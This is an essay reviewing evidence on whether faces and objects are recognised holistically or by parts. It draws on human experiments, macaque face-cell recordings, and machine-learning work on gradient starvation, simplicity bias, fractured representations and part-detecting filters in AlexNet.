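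Leong and colleagues found that the inversion and part-whole effects went together with a good memory for faces, but the composite effect was largely separate. This only partly fits the idea that all these effects come from a single holistic process, since people who showed one strongly should then also show the others strongly. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) likewise conclude from a review of the evidence that people perceive faces holistically, but probably not by matching them to a single, unified template. The experiments therefore give good evidence that the arrangement of a face affects how people perceive its parts, but much weaker evidence for Tanaka and Farah's stronger idea that the parts have no separate representation.

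### Recognising things from their parts

Words should be good candidates for holistic recognition, since adult readers have seen the common ones many thousands of times. To test this, Pelli, Farell and Moore (2003), in *The Remarkable Inefficiency of Word Recognition*, added visual noise to words and measured how much contrast people needed to read them. They compared people with an ideal observer, a calculation of the best performance the information in the image allows.

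An ideal observer can treat a word as one pattern and pool faint evidence from all its letters, so it needs no more total contrast energy for a long word than for a short one. People needed enough energy to identify each letter separately, so their efficiency fell in inverse proportion to word length. This inefficiency remained even when the word could only be one of the five most common three-letter words in English.

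The word superiority effect does not necessarily conflict with this. *Change detection versus change localization for faces, houses, and words* explains that people recognise a letter better when it is part of a word than when it appears alone or in a meaningless string. But knowledge of spelling can help a reader identify an unclear letter even if the visual system has to detect each letter separately first. The same could be true of faces, so an advantage for the whole does not rule out separate detectors for the parts.

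In *Visual Features of Intermediate Complexity and Their Use in Classification*, Ullman, Vidal-Naquet and Sali (2002) cut pictures of faces and cars into fragments of many sizes and calculated how much information each fragment gave about whether a new picture belonged to the same class. Fragments of intermediate size and detail were the most informative. A fragment that includes most of one person's face rarely matches anything but a face, though it matches few other faces. A tiny fragment, such as a short edge, matches nearly every face and nearly everything else.

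The same trade-off appears in the invented collection of 1,000 images, 100 of which show cars. Determining whether an image shows a car takes 0.47 bits of information on average. Knowing whether a wheel is visible provides 0.26 bits, while the rare taxi sign provides only 0.02 and the common road 0.06. A system that could use only one of these cues should use the wheel. This kind of calculation shows which fragments would be useful, but not which ones people use.

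In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) started with patches of photographs that people could recognise, then made them slightly smaller or less detailed at each step until people could no longer recognise them. About 14,000 people took part online. Each saw only one patch from any photograph, so nobody could recognise a small patch by remembering a larger one.

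The result was a set of minimal images, which most people could recognise but which became unrecognisable to most after one more small reduction. People can therefore recognise an object from a small fragment of it. Those who recognised a minimal image could also identify the smaller parts within it, which suggests that they were interpreting the fragment as a piece of a particular object rather than simply responding to it as a cue.

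Gosselin and Schyns (2001) developed a method called Bubbles to find which regions of a picture people use. They covered photographs of faces with a mask that had soft-edged holes in random places, and adjusted the number of holes so that people answered correctly about 75% of the time. Over many trials, they could work out which regions led to correct answers when revealed. The useful regions depended on the question. People relied mostly on the mouth to judge whether a face had an expression, but the eyes were much more important for judging whether it was male or female.

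Bubbles shows where the useful information is, but not how people combine it. If the eyes are important, people might be recognising the eyes alone or using them as part of a pattern that covers the whole face. The mask may also lead people to rely on parts, because it keeps them from seeing the whole face.

### What face cells in monkeys respond to

The inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system, has several small regions called face patches, in which many cells respond more to faces than to other objects. Early recordings suggested that some cells there detect whole faces. Tanaka and Farah cite 1984 experiments by Robert Desimone and colleagues in which deleting one part of a face did not greatly weaken the cells' responses, but scrambling all the parts abolished them. This is the result we would expect from a configural feature that can tolerate a missing part.

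Other cells in the face patches look more like eye detectors. Issa and DiCarlo (2012), in *Precedence of the Eye Region in Neural Processing of Faces*, recorded from the earliest face patch and found a high concentration of cells that counted as "face-selective" on standard image sets. Many of these cells were tuned to a single eye, on the side opposite the cell's brain hemisphere. The standard test compares pictures of faces with those of other objects. Since almost every picture of a face includes eyes, the test cannot distinguish a face cell from an eye cell, just as ordinary photographs cannot distinguish a car feature from a wheel feature.

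One way around this problem is to use objects that look like faces but have no real eyes. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, used photographs of everyday objects in which people see faces, an illusion called pareidolia. An egg yolk or a hole in a leather belt might serve as an eye, but out of the picture it is just a yolk or a hole. Each photograph had a matched control showing the same kind of object without the illusion.

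Sharma and colleagues recorded from 208 sites in the central inferotemporal cortex and 163 in the anterior part, a later stage of processing. Eight macaques took part, and one provided recordings from both areas. The monkeys saw 100 illusory faces, 100 controls, 40 real faces and 40 other objects, each for a tenth of a second.

Sharma and colleagues measured a site's preference for one set of images over another with d′, the difference between the average responses to the two sets divided by the typical spread of responses within them. They classed a site as a face site if its d′ for real faces over other objects was above 1. These sites also preferred illusory faces to the controls, with an average d′ of 0.30 in the central area and 0.53 in the anterior one. The more strongly a site preferred real faces, the more strongly it tended to prefer illusory ones (correlations of 0.70 and 0.61).

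At this point, a researcher might conclude that the cells see faces in objects just as people do. Three further comparisons suggest otherwise.

People had rated 200 illusory faces from 0 to 10 for how easily they could see a face. These ratings explained about 0% of the variation in the responses of face sites in the central area and about 2% in the anterior one, which suggests that the cells were not responding to how face-like an image was. Sharma and colleagues also compared the ten illusory faces with the lowest ratings to the ten controls with the highest. People found the two groups about equally face-like, but the face sites still responded more strongly to the illusory faces.

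Next, Sharma and colleagues cut each image into quarters and shuffled them, which kept most of the parts intact but destroyed the face. Among 100 people who rated a subset of 34 images, scrambling lowered the average rating of illusory faces from 7.2 to 1.8, while unscrambled controls averaged 0.9. People who said they never tried to mentally reassemble the pieces rated scrambled illusory faces about as low as the controls. Their ability to tell illusory faces from controls, also measured as d′, fell to 15% of its original value. On the same images, the cells kept 37% of their preference in the central area and 57% in the anterior one.

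Even this loss was not clearly due to the missing face. Scrambling also reduced the preference of sites that were not face-selective, and in the anterior area the reduction was about as large. The new edges and positions created by scrambling might affect cells that are not involved in processing faces.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also showed each quarter of the image alone, in its original position, and added up the responses. The figures below show the preference for illusory faces over controls in these summed responses, as a share of the preference for the full image.

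| Quarters shown separately | Central face sites | Anterior face sites |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 78% | 63% |
| Only those with the "eyes" | 75% | 78% |
| Only those without the "eyes" | 43% | about 12–15% |

The d′ values in the rows don't sum because d′ depends on the spread of responses as well as on the difference between averages. In the anterior area, the "eye" quarters had a higher d′ alone than all four quarters together, probably because the other quarters added variation but little difference between averages. People gave the "eye" quarters alone an average rating of only 1.1 out of 10. Their ability to tell these quarters from the matching quarters of the controls was only about 15% of what it was for full images.

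Sharma and colleagues also predicted the cells' preference for illusory faces without using any faces. They modeled each site's responses with an artificial network trained to classify objects, and fitted the model using only the control images and other objects. Its predictions for illusory faces correlated with the measured preferences at 0.71 in the central area and 0.76 in the anterior one. The cells' general preference for certain shapes and contrasts was enough to explain much of their apparent preference for faces.

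In this experiment, the cells behaved more like fragment features than like detectors of a whole face. They did prefer illusory faces, but a researcher who named them after the faces people see in those images would have been wrong about what drives them.

### How far the result extends

The signal at each site combined the activity of several nearby cells, which could have hidden a few cells that depended on the face-like arrangement among others that did not. The preference for illusory faces was also much weaker than the preference for real ones. Real faces may engage a sensitivity to arrangement that illusory ones, such as a belt buckle, do not.

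The cells were from monkeys and the ratings were from people, so the comparison between cells and perception was also a comparison between species. Monkeys look longer at illusory faces than at other objects, but they also like to look at small round things, so nobody knows whether they see the illusion. Sharma and colleagues suggest that monkeys may rely more on local details than people do.

Information about the whole could also be spread across many cells, so Sharma and colleagues tried to predict the human ratings from the combined activity of all the sites in each area. The predictions explained 2.5% of the variation in the ratings for the central area and 6.7% for the anterior one, although the reliability of the data would have allowed up to 61% and 78%. These results give little support for a representation of the whole face spread across cells, but they don't rule one out. The method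 used only weighted sums of activity at these particular sites, and other cells or a more complicated combination might predict the ratings better.

Experiments with real faces give more support to holistic coding. Cutting a face into many small pieces greatly reduces the response of face cells, but it also damages the eyes. Turning the face upside down leaves every part intact, yet *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding* (Taubert, Van Belle and colleagues, 2018) notes that this also lowers the cells' average response. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) concluded that cells in the middle face patch analyse faces both by their parts and as wholes. The cells detected particular groups of parts and were also sensitive to the geometry of the features.

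The answer may depend on which face patch a researcher records from. Scientific American's *The Neural Seat of the Thatcher Face Illusion* describes recordings from macaques looking at faces with inverted eyes and mouths. Responses in a middle face patch matched the illusion, but those in an anterior patch did not. In people, one brain-imaging study found that a face-selective area in the superior temporal sulcus tracked the illusion, while the fusiform face area, the best-known human face region, did not. Rezlescu and Susilo (2014), in *What can the Thatcher illusion tell us about face processing*, dispute this conclusion on conceptual and statistical grounds.

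*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues, 2022) found little sign that cells become more holistic at later stages, where they distinguish one individual from another. The researchers swapped the eyes, mouths, outer faces and bodies between photographs of ten monkeys to create realistic new individuals. Ten sets of eyes and ten mouths, for example, gave 100 different inner faces. They then recorded from 403 cells in two anterior face patches, 208 of them face-selective, while monkeys looked at each of 1,350 images at least ten times.

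This design allowed Waidmann and colleagues to separate the effect of each part from the effect of particular combinations. One cell responded to images that contained the mouth of monkey number 4. The choice of mouth explained 47% of the variation in its responses, the choice of eyes 1%, and the interaction between them another 1%. Most cells likewise responded mainly to one part, with very little interaction between parts. Some kept responding to their preferred part when it took up only 0.3% of the image and everything else had changed, including the rest of the face, the body and the background.

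However, all the recombined faces had their parts in the normal places. The experiment shows that the cells' responses depended on whose mouth was shown and hardly at all on whose eyes went with it, but it is less informative about whether the mouth had to be in a face. Waidmann and colleagues also showed the parts alone, and some cells responded more to the isolated part while others responded more to the combined image.

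Together, cells like these could still identify a whole face. If some cells indicate whose eyes are present and others indicate whose mouth is present, their joint activity differs for each of the 100 combinations. A later stage of the brain could use this pattern to recognize the whole face, even though examining the cells one at a time would reveal only responses to parts.

Brain imaging has the opposite limitation, because it measures many thousands of cells at once. In *The Fusiform Face Area Is Engaged in Holistic, Not Parts-Based, Representation* (2012), Zhang, Li and colleagues scanned 13 students while they judged whether two faces had the same eyes and mouth. The parts were either in their normal places or in a fixed scrambled arrangement. The students were right 84.7% of the time with normal faces and 72.7% with scrambled ones.

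Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if the students used a brain region's activity to make these judgements, the pattern of that activity should be more consistent when they answered correctly than when they made mistakes. In the right fusiform face area, this was true for normal faces but not for scrambled ones. In the occipital face area, an earlier region, it was true for both. This suggests that the earlier region helps people compare parts in any arrangement, while the fusiform face area helps only when the parts form a face.

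The sample was small and the key statistical result was not strong (p = 0.04). Average activity in the fusiform face area was almost as high for scrambled faces as for normal ones, and it showed no holistic effect. The effect appeared only in the detailed pattern of activity and its relation to the students' answers.

### Having a concept and spotting its instances

People who recognise something by a part may still know a great deal about the whole. Psychologists have long distinguished between a concept's core, which determines what falls under it, and an identification procedure, which people use to pick out instances quickly. The core of "grandmother" is being the mother of a parent. People might look for grey hair and a pushchair to spot a grandmother in a park, but they know that a grandmother who dyes her hair is still a grandmother.

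Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) showed in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* that how people recognise members of a category can easily differ from what defines the category. Earlier experiments had found that people consider some members better examples than others, such as robins among birds, and recognise the better examples faster. Many psychologists took this as evidence that everyday concepts consist of typical features and have no definitions. Armstrong and colleagues ran the same kinds of experiment with odd numbers, a category whose exact definition everyone knows.

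People also rated some odd numbers as better examples of the category than others. On a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one), they gave 3 an average score of 1.6 and 447 an average of 3.7. They were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to the category. Yet the participants knew that a number is either odd or not, and those who said that degrees of oddness made no sense still went on to give graded ratings.

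A person can therefore give graded responses and still have the exact concept. A psychologist who measured only reaction times might have concluded that the participants took "odd number" to mean something like "small, familiar number ending in 3 or 7". Their knowledge of the rule would have become obvious only when someone asked them to explain their answers or judge a difficult case.

The distinction is less clear for ordinary concepts. There is no agreed definition of a car or a face that could serve as the core, and Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman themselves doubted that dividing concepts in two would solve the problem for categories such as fruit. But the distinction doesn't require a perfect definition. A person who usually recognizes cars by their wheels can still see that a car on bricks is a car, and that a wheel leaning against a garage is not. They can also correct a mistaken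 first impression after a closer look.

People seem to combine strategies in a similar way in perception, and those who prefer details can still see the whole. Watson (2013), in *Implications of holistic face processing in autism and schizophrenia*, reviewed studies of people with these conditions, who tend to focus on local details. In one common task, a large letter is made up of many small ones. When the large and small letters differed, autistic children had more trouble identifying the large letter, while other children had more trouble with the small ones. The autistic children performed like the others when researchers told them which size to attend to. Watson also found that people with autism or schizophrenia process faces holistically, even though they recognise them less well overall.

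One mind can therefore recognise things by fragments and also have the whole concept. A cell that responds to eyes, or a unit in an artificial network that responds to wheels, may be one step in how a system with a much fuller grasp of faces or cars identifies them. But that fuller grasp can't be assumed. The evidence that people have it comes from what they do when the usual cue is missing or misleading, and a network has to pass the same kind of test.

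## Why training can favour a few predictive parts

An image classifier learns from labelled photographs, and most photographs of cars show wheels. The classifier may therefore reach almost perfect training accuracy without learning much about the rest of the car. Researchers developed much of the theory of how this happens in 2020, mainly using small networks and artificial data. In 2025 and 2026, researchers took up the related question of whether a network that makes no mistakes may still represent things in disconnected pieces.

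### How one part can crowd out the others

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. The network produces an output for each training example, a loss function measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. When there are two possible answers, such as "car" and "not a car", the usual loss function is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m measures how strongly the output favours the correct answer. It is 0 when the output favours neither answer and negative when it favours the wrong one.

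The slope of the loss determines how strongly an example pulls on the weights. The size of this pull is 1/(1 + e^m), also written sigmoid(−m), which is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer:

| Margin | Probability of the correct answer | Pull on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

Suppose the wheel alone gives a photograph of a car a margin of 5. The photograph's pull on every weight is then about 75 times weaker than at the start of training. That includes the weights that could learn to detect windows, so the network learns about windows very slowly from then on. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

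An invented model with two weights shows how large the effect can be. Every photograph of a car shows both a wheel and a window, and the wheel's signal is three times as strong. The margin is m = 3a + b, where a is the weight on the wheel, b is the weight on the window, and both start at 0. During training, each photograph changes a three times as much as b, so a stays three times as large as b. When the margin reaches 5, the wheel contributes 4.5 and the window 0.5. If grass then hides the wheel, the probability of "car" falls from 99.3% to 62%.

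More training would hardly help. For the window to contribute 2.5, the total margin would have to reach 25, and with small, steady steps this would take about 470 million times as long as reaching 5. In this model, the window contributes so little only because the wheel is easier to learn. If the two signals were equally strong, each part would contribute 2.5 when the margin reached 5, and the probability of "car" would still be 92% with either part out of view.

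*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a related result for two features in a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its weights. If one feature is stronger than the other and the training examples mix the two, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. These features are directions that depend on the network and the data, and they need not match parts that a person would name.

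The effect also appeared in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units, which learned to separate two sets of points on a plane. At first no straight line could separate the sets, and the network used both coordinates to form a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the sets slightly apart, just enough for a straight line to separate them, a network trained on the new points used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and standard techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, did not bring back the curved boundary.

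*Gradient Starvation* proposes penalising large outputs instead, which holds back the stronger feature and lets the weaker one grow. In one test, networks had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with each digit coloured red or green. The colour matched the answer in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and one trained with the penalty scored 68.4%. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%, close to the best possible score of 75%, which was limited by mislabelled images. The penalised network had also learned the colour, but it had learned enough about shape to outweigh it. Its score may be too high, because the researchers used the test images to choose the training settings.

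### Simple features can beat more reliable ones

A feature is also easier to learn when its relation to the answer is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets that let them control this simplicity exactly. Each example was a list of numbers, and each number was a feature that predicted the answer perfectly on its own. For a simple feature, one cut-off separated the two classes. For a complex one, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs.

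In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. To find out which features it used, they scrambled some of them, replacing their values with those from other, randomly chosen examples. They scored the network by the area under its precision-recall curve, for which guessing gave 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. The score fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simple feature but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all 249 complex ones.

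The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones.

In another dataset, the networks relied on the simple feature even though it could give the right answer only 95% of the time, while each complex feature could give it every time. They scored 94–95% on new examples. A network therefore won't necessarily learn the most diagnostic part. It could rely on a car's wheel even if the window were better evidence, because it can detect wheels by a simpler rule.

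Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with images. They placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks, including GoogLeNet, learned to use only the digit. Swapping the vehicles had no effect on their answers, although GoogLeNet could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

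The choice between features is unusually clear-cut in these datasets. A digit above a photograph is much simpler than anything in the photograph, and it is always there. The parts of a real car differ less in simplicity, there is no agreed way to measure that difference, and any part may be out of view.

### Why different networks may learn different parts

In the invented collection of 1,000 images, 20 of the 100 cars have no visible wheels. A network that recognises cars by their wheels will at first get these 20 wrong, so they will keep causing large changes to its weights. Through these changes, the network could learn to recognise cars by their windows as well. But it can also reduce its loss by memorising the 20 images, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*.

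Their theory applies to what they call multi-view data, in which any of several features is enough to identify a class. One can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, for example, but the wheels may not be visible when the car faces the camera. In their simplest illustration, each class has two such features. Both appear in 80% of the images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%.

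A network quickly learns one feature for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images. Those images then have little further effect on training. The other 10% are too few for the network to learn the missing features, so it memorises these images using incidental details. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, the random starting weights help determine which feature the network learns, so it can fail to learn one part even if that part is as strong as the other. The units respond only faintly to weak signals, so a detector that starts slightly ahead can learn much faster than the other. In the model with two weights, by contrast, equally strong parts grew together.

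Allen-Zhu and Li prove their result for a two-layer network and many classes. Let μ be the share of images that clearly show only one of their class's two features. A single network misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new images, because about half of those single-feature images lack the feature it learned. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, has an error of at most 0.01μ (0.001μ in the formal theorem), because its members have learned both features between them. If μ is 20%, as in the simple illustration, the error is about 10% for one network and at most 0.2% for the ensemble.

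The same low limit applies to a single network trained to reproduce the ensemble's outputs, which is called knowledge distillation. This network is no larger than the others and learns from the same images, but its targets contain more information. If a car's headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes, the label is still just "car", but the ensemble outputs "car, with a small chance of cat". To reproduce that output, the new network has to detect the eye-like shape, even if it can already recognise every cat in the training set by its ears.

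Allen-Zhu and Li also compared these methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using a standard image network called ResNet-34:

| Training method | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| One network | 71.7% |
| Ten networks trained jointly as one large model | 68.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks trained separately | 76.9% |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | 73.7% |

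The large model had as many weights as the ensemble but did worse than a single network, so size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage. The theory's explanation fits the finding that separately trained networks responded to different areas of the same car photographs. But distillation recovered only about 2 of the ensemble's 5 extra percentage points, while the theory predicts it will recover nearly all of them.

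In Shah and colleagues' datasets, even ensembles ignored every complex feature. One would expect this if the same feature is simplest for every network, because averaging helps only when different networks learn different parts.

A later challenge to the multi-view theory concerned self-distillation, in which a new network learns from the outputs of one earlier network of the same design. Under the theory, self-distillation helps because the new network combines the earlier one's features with some of its own, so repeating it should keep adding features. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* with two kinds of image network under 12 combinations of settings. The first round improved average accuracy in 11 of the 12, but the second improved it further in only three. Most of the changes were smaller than 0.3 percentage points, so this is fairly weak evidence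 against the theory. Pham and colleagues suggest that self-distillation instead helps training find solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

A network may hold information about a feature that its output ignores, and last-layer retraining tests for this. Researchers freeze every layer of a trained network except the last, then retrain that layer on examples where the shortcut the network relied on no longer predicts the answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson reported in 2022 that this alone often corrected a network's reliance on the background of a photograph. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have carried usable information about the object itself. The original network's mistakes came largely from how its last layer weighted that information.

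Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar redundancy in the middle of a network. They froze a trained network and fed the activations of an intermediate layer into new networks. A new network reached 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with all 64 of the layer's detectors and 76.9% with only an eighth of them. In a different setup, the same cut reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 69.2%. The new networks could therefore still recognise many images from a small share of the activations, although this does not show that the detectors corresponded to different parts of objects.

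How much information a network leaves unused may depend on when training stops. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that in some small networks the bias towards simple features becomes stronger late in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may be more useful for new tasks, and their experiments with pairs of digits and photographs support this. A network trained until its loss is almost zero may therefore have lost information it had earlier in training.

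A classifier's reliance on wheels is weak evidence about what its earlier layers represent. An engineer might be able to build a better car detector from those layers' activations, but would need photographs of cars without visible wheels to train it.

### How the training objective changes what a network learns

In the experiments above, each example had a single label. A wheel can be enough to predict the label "car", and once a network has learned to use it, training on that label teaches it little more. Many large models instead learn from the data itself, without labels, which is called self-supervised learning. For instance, an image model might have to fill in a hidden area of a photograph. The wheel helps much less here, because it doesn't determine the shape of the windscreen or the colour of the doors.

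Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A label chosen from 100 classes carries at most 6.6 bits of information, while a passage of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 predictions. Many of these remain uncertain even for a very good model, so the gradients do not shrink as they do when a classifier fits its training set. Different predictions also depend on different aspects of a concept. In a story about a liar, one sentence may depend on what the liar knows and another on what the victim believes.

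This makes a model less likely to learn only one part of a concept, but does not rule it out. Starvation can still occur within a single kind of prediction if an easy cue, such as a common phrase, makes the next token almost certain. A model can also learn many parts without connecting them.

For example, a language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello came to encode the state of the board, which it had never been shown. But later analysis suggested that the model computed the board state from many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to A4 with B4 and C4 already occupied. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, cite this as a sign of a more general problem.

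### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background. The ideal alternative is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent things stay separate.

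A fragment feature detects only part of a concept, such as a car's wheels, so a network that relies on it will miss some cars. In a fractured representation, separate mechanisms detect the wheels, windows and doors. Together they might recognise every car, even though nothing in the network represents cars in general. Tests of the network's answers could not then distinguish it from one that does have a general representation.

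The main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour at that point, so running it on every point produces the whole image. Researchers can turn each unit's activations into an image, which shows how the network builds up the picture.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures produced each new generation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layers and units, gave it random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two images were almost identical.

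The networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units formed an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull became symmetrical only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the trained network distorted the picture without any such pattern.

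Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the order of learning. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, so later changes built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture and did not have to find the symmetry first. They do not think gradient descent is the only cause. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley (also one of the hypothesis's proponents) used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce fixed pictures without human guidance. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests the same disorder.

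For large models, the paper relies mostly on examples of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. GPT-3 might have one general mechanism for adding and sometimes give it the wrong numbers, and GPT-4o might have been trained on too few pictures of apes' hands.

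### Replies and later tests

Kumar and colleagues found that the trained skull network remained disorderly when they looked at the main directions of variation in its activations and when they changed its weights in random directions, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways. They ran these tests because the trained network's features could be directions that combine many units, in which case examining one unit at a time could make it look disorderly when it wasn't.

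Another reply is that larger models and more data will solve the problem. GPT-4 could already add up animals as well as stationery. Kumar and colleagues accept that it may have learned a single method of addition, but say it may instead have seen enough examples to learn each case separately. They expect fractures to persist where data is scarce. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test from behaviour alone, since it is compatible with both a model's successes and its failures. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) likewise argues that these flaws are largely invisible on ordinary data, and that two representations can agree on such data but differ under intervention.

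Small networks trained by gradient descent can also become more orderly when they are pruned. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. The method worked best at a particular number of layers, which varied by picture.

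To measure the improvement, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. Networks pruned by the new method scored above zero, while those pruned by three standard methods scored zero. The measure is imperfect because a weight that doesn't affect the picture would also pass.

Two of the hypothesis's original proponents helped develop a different remedy, described in *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a second network to compress the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for making them easy to compress. This produced more regular features in a network that drew a butterfly. It also helped a small language-model-style network learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Such networks often memorise the training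 problems long before they can solve new ones. With the added reward, the network typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems. This is good evidence that the reward helps generalisation in this task, but only indirect evidence that it unifies concepts.

If a unified representation is better, it should also make a network easier to change. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built one network by hand so that both sides of the V used the same mechanism, and trained others conventionally. They then retrained each network on the right side alone, first to make the slope shallower and then to restore it. After 20 rounds, the hand-built network still reproduced the left side almost correctly, while the conventionally trained ones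 had lost much more of it.

The advantage depended on small steps and on changes that suited the network's existing structure. When Lehman and Stanley retrained the hand-built network towards a jagged wave instead, it forgot more than the others. Similarly, the Picbreeder skull image survived repeated retraining to open and close its mouth, but not retraining to add an X to one side of its face.

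All three 2026 studies used networks far smaller than a commercial language model, mostly ones that draw one picture or compute one function. They show that two networks can give the same answers while being organised very differently inside, and that training can influence which organisation develops. They do not establish how common fractured concepts are in large pretrained models. To find out, researchers would have to look inside those models, for example by changing the mechanism a model uses to count bricks and checking whether its counting of apples changes too.

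## What image networks detect: parts, objects and arrangement

Researchers have searched image networks for units that detect parts of objects, such as wheels, for more than a decade. Photographs suit this search because people can outline every wheel and door in them. A network's activations also preserve position, so a researcher can check whether a unit fires on the wheel or somewhere else on the car. Early studies found units that detect parts, though fewer than people had supposed. More recent studies have tested whether networks are also sensitive to how those parts are arranged, and found large differences between networks that label ordinary photographs about equally well.

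### Part detectors in AlexNet

AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition competition in 2012, begins with five layers of small detectors called filters. By 2016, several researchers had reported that filters in networks like this respond to parts such as wheels and faces, but most had looked at only a few pictures. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested this on a version of AlexNet trained to detect objects. They used photographs in which annotators had outlined 105 kinds of part on 16 kinds of object, such as bicycle wheels, cat heads and horse ears.

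The researchers treated every peak in a filter's activations as a possible detection of a part. A filter in the last of the five layers takes in most of the object, so they trained a simple model to turn each peak into a box of the right size and position. They scored each filter by average precision, which is high only if the filter finds most examples of a part and rarely fires on anything else. They also searched for the best combination of filters for each part, in case different filters detected different versions of it.

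Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision of 30%, which the researchers considered a generous threshold. The best combinations scored 72% for horse torsos and 59% for cat heads, but only 7% for horse ears and 3% for people's feet. When false alarms were not counted, the filters found more than half of the examples of 71 parts, so many filters responded to a part but also to many other things.

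Part detectors had seemed more common because earlier researchers looked mainly at the strongest activations. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated that approach for comparison. For each filter and kind of object, an annotator saw the ten pictures with the highest activations and judged whether the active regions covered the same thing in at least seven of them. By this standard, 59 of the 105 parts had a filter, and so did 29 parts that nobody had outlined, such as a car's grille. But the top ten pictures don't show the examples that a filter misses or its weaker false alarms. One filter's top pictures showed wheels for cars, legs for cows and paws for cats, so an annotator who saw only the cars would have called it a wheel detector.

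For any one kind of object, just 7% of the filters responded consistently to a part, even on this lenient test. Another 13% responded to something else an annotator could name, such as a colour, a patch of grass or several parts together. The rest followed no pattern people could identify.

To find out which filters the network used, the researchers set the activations of one filter at a time to zero at every position and measured how far the score for the correct class fell, averaged over all the photographs of that class. Only about 9 of the 256 filters in the last layer had a clear effect on any one class. Zeroing those nine or so together cut the average score from 69.2 to 20.6, while zeroing all the others cut it to 40.4. About 40% of the influential filters responded to a part, compared with 7% of filters in general.

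For the second measurement, the researchers left the network intact, blacked out one part in every photograph that showed it, and again recorded how far the score fell. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows mattered most for buses. For bicycles, only the wheels mattered much. This method shows how much the network depends on a part, however many filters detect it, whereas silencing a filter shows how much that filter contributes, whatever it responds to. Blacking out a part does not directly measure how diagnostic the part is, because a network may not use a diagnostic part and the outline of the blacked-out part stays visible.

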